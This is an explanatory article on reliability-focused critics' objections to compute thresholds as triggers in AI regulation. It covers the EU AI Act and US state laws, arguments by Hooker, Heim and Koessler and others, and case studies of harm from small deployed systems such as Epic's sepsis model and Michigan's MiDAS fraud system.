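# Objections from reliability-focused AI critics to compute thresholds as regulatory triggers

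## What compute thresholds and use-based rules are

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computing above which a developer training an AI model takes on extra legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents to a government office. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes a compute threshold, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with their own. Use-based rules apply to particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, regardless of the model's size. A trigger is the fact that brings a model, system or company under a legal duty, so training compute and the use of a system are both possible triggers.

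Researchers who worry mainly about unreliable AI in everyday use object that compute thresholds target hypothetical future models and miss the harm that small, brittle systems already do. Defenders answer that training compute is a measurable early sign of what a model can do, and that nobody meant the thresholds to cover every harm. Much of this disagreement depends on what each trigger counts.

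### Counting training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, uses the term in this sense. Chipmakers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for the number of operations a chip performs per second. The laws count total operations, regardless of the speed at which they are performed.

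For a large language model there is a simple estimate. Such a model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. That makes 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token:

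training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has about 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year, has about 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. It would have needed about 2.6 times as much training compute to reach the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

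The formula is an approximation. It leaves out some smaller computations, and for a model that switches on only part of its network for each token, it should count only the active parameters. The total can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. Ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, about the level of Nvidia's H100, and running at 40 percent of that rating would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them may indicate a false declaration. They also warn that there is not yet a standard method that works across different model designs.

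Deciding which computing counts toward the total is harder. Developers usually train a model in a long first phase, called pre-training, and then refine it by training it further on selected examples or with rewards for good answers. The state laws count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. They also count both whole-number and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the count by changing the number format. The EU Act's preamble refers more loosely to activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and Erben and colleagues found no scientific consensus on which activities those are. Including the later phase can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model in that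 phase. With that split, a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have a total of about 1.1 × 10^25.

None of the laws counts inference compute, the computing a finished model uses to answer a query or carry out a task. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU, US and British regimes and found that none addresses it, although a model can often do better on a hard problem if it spends longer working on it. Compute thresholds can also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model can gain much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, and its own training run may stay far below any threshold. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the state dropped that provision in March 2026, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado notes in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its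 Legal Definition Should Too*.

Legislators use training compute as a measurable proxy for general capability, which is hard to measure. General capability means how well a model performs across many different tasks, and researchers usually summarise it from benchmark scores. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. No statute with a compute threshold uses the figure as a measure of reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system works in the conditions in which people use it. A system can have an excellent average score and still fail in ways that its users cannot foresee.

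### The thresholds in law

The EU's threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The Act presumes that such a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. A developer may try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the leading ones, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It was still 10^25 FLOP as of the July 2026 consolidation.

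The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

The American figure of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached that threshold. The order required developers of models above it to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the number. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A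 foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and the ability to adapt to a wide range of tasks. In ordinary speech, "frontier model" means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but the statute uses a fixed compute threshold instead.

California also applies a test of company size. Any developer over the compute threshold must publish basic information when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A well-funded start-up with hardly any sales could therefore train a model past 10^26 and face only the lighter requirements. New York now has the same arrangement. Its original law based the company test on compute spending of more than $5 million for a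 single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, but a 2026 amendment replaced this with the $500 million revenue test, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which, unlike the other two, requires a yearly independent audit of large developers.

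In December 2026 the thresholds in force, revoked or proposed stood as follows.

| Instrument | Threshold | Status | Main duties it triggers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | AI Act Service Desk; Erben and colleagues |
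| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked | Report to the federal government | Ansari |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 | All: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two lines | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | New York State Senate |
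| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| Great American AI Act | Matches California's | Discussion draft in the US House | Would add a federal definition of a frontier model | Center for Data Innovation |

The three state laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which matters more to the dispute than the compute threshold does. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,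 or evading the control of its developer or user. A screening tool that wrongly turns away ten thousand applicants falls outside this definition however large its model is, so lowering the compute threshold would not bring it in.

SB 53 covers a narrow category of models, and California's legislators acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation. The law also requires the California Department of Technology to reassess the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model, and whether outsiders can check. A number that people can calculate in advance fits those criteria well, whatever its other faults.

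### Rules that attach to use

Suppose a mid-sized employer receives more applications than its staff can read, so it buys software that scores and ranks CVs. The software uses a small language model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens. By the formula above, training took about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is about one 17-millionth of the EU threshold and far below every other compute threshold in the table. Under a use-context trigger, the duties apply regardless of the model's size because the software helps decide who gets a job.

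The EU Act has a trigger of this sort alongside its compute threshold. It classes a system as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, for example as a safety component, or if its purpose is on Annex III's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment. If the employer used the same small model to sort invoices instead, it would no longer be high-risk. The software company could replace the small model with a frontier model and the hiring tool would still be high-risk, though the frontier model's developer might have separate duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Annex III rules will apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

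Several US states also have use-based rules, in separate laws. Maldonado cites Colorado's statute on automated decision-making, California's rules on the same subject and amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, all of which depend on how people use a system, not on how it was built.

The two kinds of trigger pick out different systems, and they also take effect at different times and on different people. A compute threshold applies early, to the developer. Erben and colleagues suggest that a company would typically know, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, that its model will cross the threshold. A use-context trigger applies only once somebody gives the system a purpose, and the duties may then fall on the firm that sells it, the employer that runs it, or both. Use-context triggers can therefore reach many more companies, since only a few can train a model with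 10^26 operations but a very large number can buy hiring software.

Both kinds of trigger can miss harmful systems and cover harmless ones. Any compute threshold would miss CV-screening software that marks down everyone who took time off to look after a child, but could cover a very large model that only drafts advertising copy. Use-based rules can miss a harmful system because people may come to rely on it for something legislators didn't think to list, and they can cover a harmless tool because it happens to work in a listed field.

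### The reliability-focused critics

These critics hold that the main danger of AI is faulty systems that people trust with consequential decisions. Among the best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* together at Princeton University, and Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to audit algorithms already in use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for many years that neural networks reason unreliably. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender were among the writers of a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which they likened to "stochastic parrots". Their views have different implications for thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, not just on the model itself. On this view, compute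 is a poor measure of safety. Marcus publicly supported California's SB 1047 in 2024, a bill with a 10^26 threshold that the governor vetoed. Gebru and Bender asked in their paper whether language models can be too big, and objected to their energy use and to training data too vast for anyone to document. They see size as part of the problem, but for reasons that have little to do with weapons or loss of control. Raji works mostly on getting outside auditors access to deployed systems, which regulators could require with or without a compute threshold.

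Some critics of thresholds also fall outside this group. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose argument Ansari summarises, objects that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to justify a fixed threshold. Someone who cared only about catastrophic risk could make the same objection.

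## The objection and the replies as arguments

No single critic has set out the whole case against compute thresholds. Pieced together from several writers, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A regulatory trigger should track what causes harm.
2. Documented harm from AI comes mostly from faulty systems in consequential uses, such as policing, hiring and health care.
3. Training compute does not track such faults.
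4. Governments set the thresholds above every model then in use, so they were aiming at conjectured harm.

Therefore compute thresholds regulate the wrong things.

Different people hold these premises, and some of them reject the conclusion.

### Where the premises come from

In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) defend the first premise by comparing vehicles. Careful adults driving Ford F-150 pickups at 10 miles an hour are less dangerous than inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90, although the pickups are heavier and more powerful. Both groups must obey the same speed limits. For AI, Frazier and Reddie want regulators to look at how people use a system and whether its training data suit that use. A model trained on English-language hospital records from North America may fail on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa,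 and regulators could not tell this from its training compute. Traffic law does not fully support the comparison, because it also regulates weight. In the United States, a commercial driver needs a special licence for a vehicle rated above 26,000 pounds, however carefully they drive. Frazier and Reddie also accept that a compute threshold could usefully trigger a closer look at a model's data.

The claim that most documented harm comes from faulty systems draws heavily on *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues. Many AI systems on the market do not work, but the paper observes that people debating AI ethics tend to assume they do and then ask whether their use is fair. Some systems attempt the impossible, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others contain engineering mistakes, fail in conditions their makers did not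 foresee, or never had the abilities the vendor advertised. None of these failures requires a large model. A 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, which the sociologist Alex Hanna co-wrote, describes wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care as the real threat from AI, and treats human extinction as imaginary. Case studies and incident records are needed to judge whether such cases make up most of the harm or only most of the documented harm.

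*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known statement that safety does not depend on the model alone. One of its examples is an email that urges someone to open an attachment before a deadline, which may be an ordinary office message or phishing. The difference lies in the attachment, which the language model never sees, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore place the main defences in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They also remark that policymakers seem to have converged on 10^26 "rather arbitrarily".

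Their essay gives less support to premise 3 than its title suggests, because it is mainly about misuse. It sets aside people's overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, a central worry of the reliability-focused critics, and adds that studying the models does make sense for such harms. A model's properties could also fail to settle whether it is safe and still be useful for deciding which developers to question. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside teams to test the most advanced models for early warning of what attackers could do with them, which requires someone to choose those models. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, makes the modest point that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting.

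Other prominent critics have said less about thresholds than their reputations might suggest. Raji and colleagues wrote before any government had adopted one. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus (2024) backed SB 1047 but called it too narrow because it dealt mainly with catastrophes costing more than half a billion dollars. He does not mention its compute threshold, so his complaint is about which harms the bill covered, not how it selected models. Governor Newsom came closer to the objection in his veto message, quoted in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024), where he called it a key question whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold.

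Gebru's position is harder to fit into the objection. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) wrote *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* while EU negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should cover general-purpose models at all. The Commission's original proposal attached duties to high-risk uses, so a model without a fixed purpose largely escaped them. They objected that companies buying a model cannot inspect its training data or repair its faults, while the developer can, and that a law covering only uses would let developers profit from products built on their models without answering for them. They proposed to cover any model versatile enough for people to adapt it to high-risk uses, including more mundane systems such as statistical models that predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed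 the brief, according to the AI Now Institute, which helped to lead the work. The brief uses versatility as its trigger and does not mention compute. It is as much an argument against relying on use-based rules alone as against exempting small models.

### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the most detailed argument against the thresholds that governments have chosen. When she wrote it, she led the research lab of Cohere, which sells language models. She argues mainly that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

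Hooker argues that small models keep overtaking large ones because developers have found better data, better fine-tuning and distillation. Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, scores lower on standard tests than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. However, the gap in parameters exaggerates the gap in compute because developers now train small models on far more text. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for the Llama model, so Falcon still used about five times as much compute. Transformer acknowledges that small models sometimes overtake large ones but replies that the most capable language models of their day have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both claims can be true, since Hooker's example compares models from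 different years and neither model came near a legal threshold.

An operation count also doesn't reflect safety work, so two models with the same count fall into the same legal class even if only one of them had safety training. Many products chain together several models that aren't powerful alone, and when Hooker wrote, no government had explained whether to add up their compute. The executive order set a special threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences, but a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. The model would then face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

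She objects to fixed thresholds on statistical grounds. Doctors can use the same birth-weight cut-off for decades because birth weight has a stable, bell-shaped distribution, but the distribution of training compute is heavily skewed and shifts from year to year. She proposes that regulators rank models on an index of several measures, which might include compute, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The EU's poverty line, set at 60 percent of median income, similarly moves as incomes change. A percentile would ensure that the rule always covered some current models. But a model's rank depends on what other developers release, so a developer could not be sure before training whether the rule would apply, and regulators would need scores for all models to find the top tenth. If developers released 2,000 models in a year, between 100 and 200 would face scrutiny even if all of them were harmless.

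Hooker does not fully accept premise 3. She notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, so size does track some faults. These relationships appear in models far below 10^25 FLOP, so they are a reason to question where legislators put the threshold. She asks governments to specify the compute measure better and to stop relying on it alone, rather than to abandon it.

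### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all four premises are true, whether the conclusion follows depends on what "harm" means in the first. If the premise means that a trigger should track the harm its own rule addresses, the conclusion does not follow, because faulty hiring software falls outside the catastrophic risks that SB 53 and the other two state laws address. If it means that every trigger should track whatever causes the most harm overall, the conclusion follows, but the premise is hard to believe. By that standard, a law requiring inspections of large dams would be misguided because most people who drown do so in rivers, lakes and swimming pools.

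The scope reply is that evidence about one risk does not refute a rule for another. In its 2025 comments on California's draft report on frontier AI, the Institute for Law & AI says a good threshold should correlate with the risk or benefit the policy is meant to address. Transformer says that compute thresholds are poorly suited to racial bias or non-consensual sexual images and that these need other rules.

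The reply succeeds logically, but it doesn't establish much. It leaves open whether compute tracks catastrophic risk, which Hooker doubts. It also works better for the American laws than for the EU Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable effects on public health and fundamental rights. A general-purpose model that gave unreliable medical advice to millions of people might well meet that definition, and in that case the critics' question about faults concerns the very risks the Act is meant to address.

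### Heim and Koessler's defence

Heim and Koessler wrote *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) partly in answer to Hooker. The paper shares its main title with the later Commission study by Erben and colleagues. Heim and Koessler list six properties that make training compute usable in law, each with a weakness that they or their opponents point out.

| Property | Reason | Weakness |
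|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | More compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more damage | The relationship is loose and may change |
| Easy to measure | Developers can calculate it from the model's design or from hardware records | Governments have not agreed on what to count |
| Hard to evade | With the same methods, less compute means a weaker model | Methods improve |
| Known early | Developers plan expensive runs in advance | Later improvements can add ability |
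| Checkable from outside | Cloud companies can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model | Training spread over many owners' machines is hard to trace |
| Tracks cost | Only well-funded organisations can afford the largest runs | Computing gets cheaper |

The first property matters most, and Heim and Koessler claim it cautiously. They describe a chain in which more compute goes with lower loss (a model's average error on the prediction task used in training), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Imperfect correlations can weaken quickly along such a chain. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, for example, where 1 is a perfect match, and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Without that assumption it could be even lower, since two links of 0.7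 are compatible with no correlation at all between the ends. The scaling laws that defenders cite describe only the link from compute to loss, so showing that compute tracks risk also requires measuring the other links.

It is uncertain whether more capable models cause more or less harm through ordinary faults. Heim and Koessler argue that people will use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures and biased answers could do more harm. They concede in a footnote that better models may also fail less often, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. If a new model made half as many errors per decision but companies used it for three times as many decisions, the total number of errors would rise by half. So by the defenders' own account, premise 3 is neither proved nor disproved. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the scope reply,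 because a defender who counts wider reliance as a reason for a threshold has brought reliability back into its scope.

Both sides cite the same estimate, that developers can improve a model after its main training run by as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. Hooker takes this as evidence that thresholds ignore a large part of a model's risk. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a roughly tenfold margin. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the margin would cover the lower end of the range but not the upper. Heim and Koessler also expect these techniques to leave the ranking of models roughly unchanged, which is enough for a law meant to pick out the most capable models of the moment, but not for one meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger.

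Heim and Koessler mainly argue that a threshold should be an "initial filter". Crossing it leads to notification and testing, and the test results then determine which precautions the developer must take. Legislators should attach duties that are cheaper to meet and less final to cruder measures. EU law treats online platforms similarly. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess their systemic risks, but the user count does not determine what they must do about them. Heim and Koessler also say that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would address bias in hiring, education and public services mainly through rules on use, with some duties on models, and would address privacy and copyright through duties on all general-purpose models.

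A compute threshold used as a first filter works well for harmless models that exceed it. Their developers can show that the models are harmless and drop the extra precautions, which is roughly how the EU's rebuttal procedure works. The filter doesn't catch dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the testing stage. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but it has to learn of the danger some other way. Some laws also require more than notification and testing. The EU Act requires developers above the threshold to reduce systemic risks and secure their models, so Heim and Koessler have to argue that codes of practice can make these precautions depend on test results.

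The claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade has a similar limit. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article, points out that compute costs money, so developers will try to use less of it even without a law. Heim and Koessler call this ordinary progress rather than evasion, because a developer who cut compute without improving its methods would get a weaker model. The distinction hardly matters to a regulator, because the rule doesn't cover a dangerous model below the threshold, whatever its developer's motives. Heim and Koessler accept that legislators will have to revise the threshold, but are unsure whether to lower it because methods are improving or raise it because cheaper computing brings more companies under the rule.

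### Sparing small developers

Defenders also argue that compute thresholds protect small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a final training run cost about $70 million at 10^26 operations and about $7 million at 10^25, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Transformer adds that the main alternative, testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, would impose expensive evaluations on start-ups, most of which would be wasted on models that plainly pose no such danger.

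The protection shrinks as hardware improves. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of a given size would cost a tenth as much in about seven years, and a 10^26 run would cost about $7 million by 2031. California's legislators added a revenue test in addition to the compute threshold to protect smaller start-ups, according to a 2025 California Assembly analysis of SB 53.

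A critic can also deny that sparing small developers is a good thing. It is an advantage only if their products are unlikely to do much damage, and if premise 2 is right, a small vendor of hiring software may be the sort of company that regulators should examine. The cost argument favours compute thresholds over universal testing for dangerous capabilities, but not over rules for hiring tools, which would not require tests for bioweapons knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes, however, that the cost of complying with such rules may deter companies from adopting AI at all. It also criticises rules based on models, because a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing that runs it.

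### Thresholds above every existing model

Premise 4 is a claim about dates, and it was true only of the general American figure. The two sides agreed about that figure. Hooker wrote in 2024 that no deployed model met the executive order's criterion, and Heim told TIME in June of that year that SB 1047 would cover no existing system. The order's separate threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, was much easier to reach, and Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold. Some existing models had already crossed the EU's threshold before the Act entered into force. Heim and Koessler note that by July 2024 a developer had reported crossing 10^25 FLOP with Inflection-2, and that outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too.

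The premise is no longer true for 10^26 either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed that figure in early 2025, and later models have too. Anyone who makes the objection today has to drop the premise or state it in the past tense.

It was a weak step even in 2023. Heim and Koessler say that the American threshold was meant for future models, and Transformer describes the threshold's targets as "anticipated" risks, such as real help for an amateur building a bioweapon, which models could not give then but might soon. If a law requires tests when models reach a new scale, the tests can show whether the conjecture was right. Hooker's complaint that no government had justified its number is harder to answer. A legislature may reasonably prepare for risks that have not appeared yet, but it should be able to say why it expects trouble at 10^26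 operations and not at a tenth of that number or ten times it.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that a precaution needs more justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. By those tests, the 2023 executive order needed more justification than SB 53, which went through a legislature and mostly requires disclosure. They mainly oppose attempts to keep powerful models out of circulation, which they expect to fail as training gets cheaper. They prefer measures that build resilience, such as better security for hospitals and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But they count transparency and auditing requirements as common ground with people who fear AI more than they do, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*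 (2025) treats reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal. A threshold that only requires developers to report what they are building is compatible with these positions.

### Lawmakers' limited time and money

The scope reply assumes that a legislature can have both kinds of rule. Critics answer that time and money are limited, so a sound rule for one risk may leave less of both for addressing another. Hooker points to a severe shortage of technical staff in government. Frazier and Reddie warn that a focus on compute may divert attention and resources from better indicators of harm. Marcus feared that once SB 1047 passed, legislators would think they had taken care of AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute charged in The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly* (2023) that by talking about hypothetical future systems, industry figures "position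 accountability right out into the future".

The answer is coherent, but it changes the conclusion. Critics are now claiming that thresholds are a poor use of scarce attention, which could be true even if compute tracked catastrophic risk perfectly. To support this claim, they need evidence that work on compute thresholds takes time away from use-based rules, and that lawmakers would otherwise have spent that time on those rules rather than on tax or housing. None of the four premises establishes either point.

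There are reasons to doubt both. The California legislature had many other AI bills before it at the same time as SB 1047, on subjects such as deepfakes and political advertising. Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, described it as one piece of a puzzle. The EU put both kinds of trigger into one Act. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, argues that rules against immediate harms can lay the groundwork for later rules on advanced AI, because lawmakers can amend an existing statute instead of writing a new one. The reverse could also happen, if an office set up to read frontier safety reports later began to oversee hiring software. Only the record of what legislatures and regulators have done can show which of these possibilities is common.

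Limited staff is also a reason to use a filter that is easy to apply. An office able to examine 20 models a year could handle a compute threshold that covered 15. Hooker's percentile, applied to 2,000 releases, would send it at least 100, and a use-based rule might bring in thousands of hiring, lending and medical systems unless the sellers and users did most of the checking themselves. But a manageable workload isn't necessarily the best use of staff, who might prevent more harm by inspecting one widely used hiring tool than by reading a fifteenth safety framework. To compare the two, a legislature would need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, which is the question that critics and defenders disagree on most.

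## Case studies of harm from small deployed systems

Critics who say that compute thresholds miss the real damage usually cite particular systems, such as those used for hospital alarms, benefits administration or face matching. Five cases from the United States and the Netherlands are documented well enough to check what failed, who relied on the system and roughly how much compute it takes to build one like it.

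### Two hospital algorithms

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert setting tested, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of the stays with alerts, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

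The researchers also measured the model's area under the curve, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model reached 0.63, well below the figure the company had reported.

Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more patients. The area under the curve would still have been 0.63, because it covers every possible threshold. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it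 relied on billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

Nobody has counted the patients harmed. A missed alert harms a patient only if the doctors and nurses also miss the sepsis. The study suggests that the possible benefit was small. Of all the patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 (7 percent) who had not received antibiotics in time. The university paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that at two county emergency departments, the model avoided flagging patients without sepsis about as often as random alerts would have.

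Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and measured areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. False alarms remained common. At a setting that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The first version, which more than 100 health-care organisations still used in August 2025, had areas under the curve between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four health systems. The model was the same at all four, so a hospital could not have used training compute to predict how well it would perform there.

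An algorithm can also do harm when it predicts what its developer intended. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a commercial product that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The developer had trained it to predict each patient's future health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. In a simulation, correcting the disparity raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers describe the algorithm as affecting millions of patients.

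This case fits awkwardly with complaints about unreliable AI because the fault lay in the choice of what to predict. A bigger model trained to predict the same thing would probably have reproduced the bias.

### Accusations and arrests

Unlike a sepsis alert, which doctors can ignore, the software Michigan's unemployment agency used made decisions on its own. Between 2013 and 2015, the $52 million system, called MiDAS, looked for fraud in unemployment claims and automatically added large penalties. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later admitted it had failed to have a person double-check the results.

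One of the main faults was that the agency took the quarterly wages employers reported and spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in seven weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining six. Averaging would show $500 in every week, so the claimant would appear to have worked while collecting benefits. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) attributed 72 percent of the 6,872 reversals in one batch of reviewed cases to this practice. The US Department of Labor had disallowed it by then.

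The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review that August. According to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it had reversed 85 percent of 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator. That is about 44,000 reversals in total, or 70 percent of the cases reviewed. The rate for the second group may be lower because investigators prevented some errors or because they received stronger cases, but it was still nearly half. An often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier check of only some cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

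According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings were reversed had received too much money but had not intended fraud. They had nonetheless been penalized for fraud. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and describes seized wages and tax refunds, foreclosures and bankruptcies. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million.

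Face recognition software only suggests a name, and the police make the arrest. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the software searches a database for the faces whose numbers are closest to the suspect's. In a large database, mistakes are likely even if the network is very accurate. If it wrongly matched two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs would turn up about ten innocent people. A match can give police a lead, but they need other evidence to tell whether it is right.

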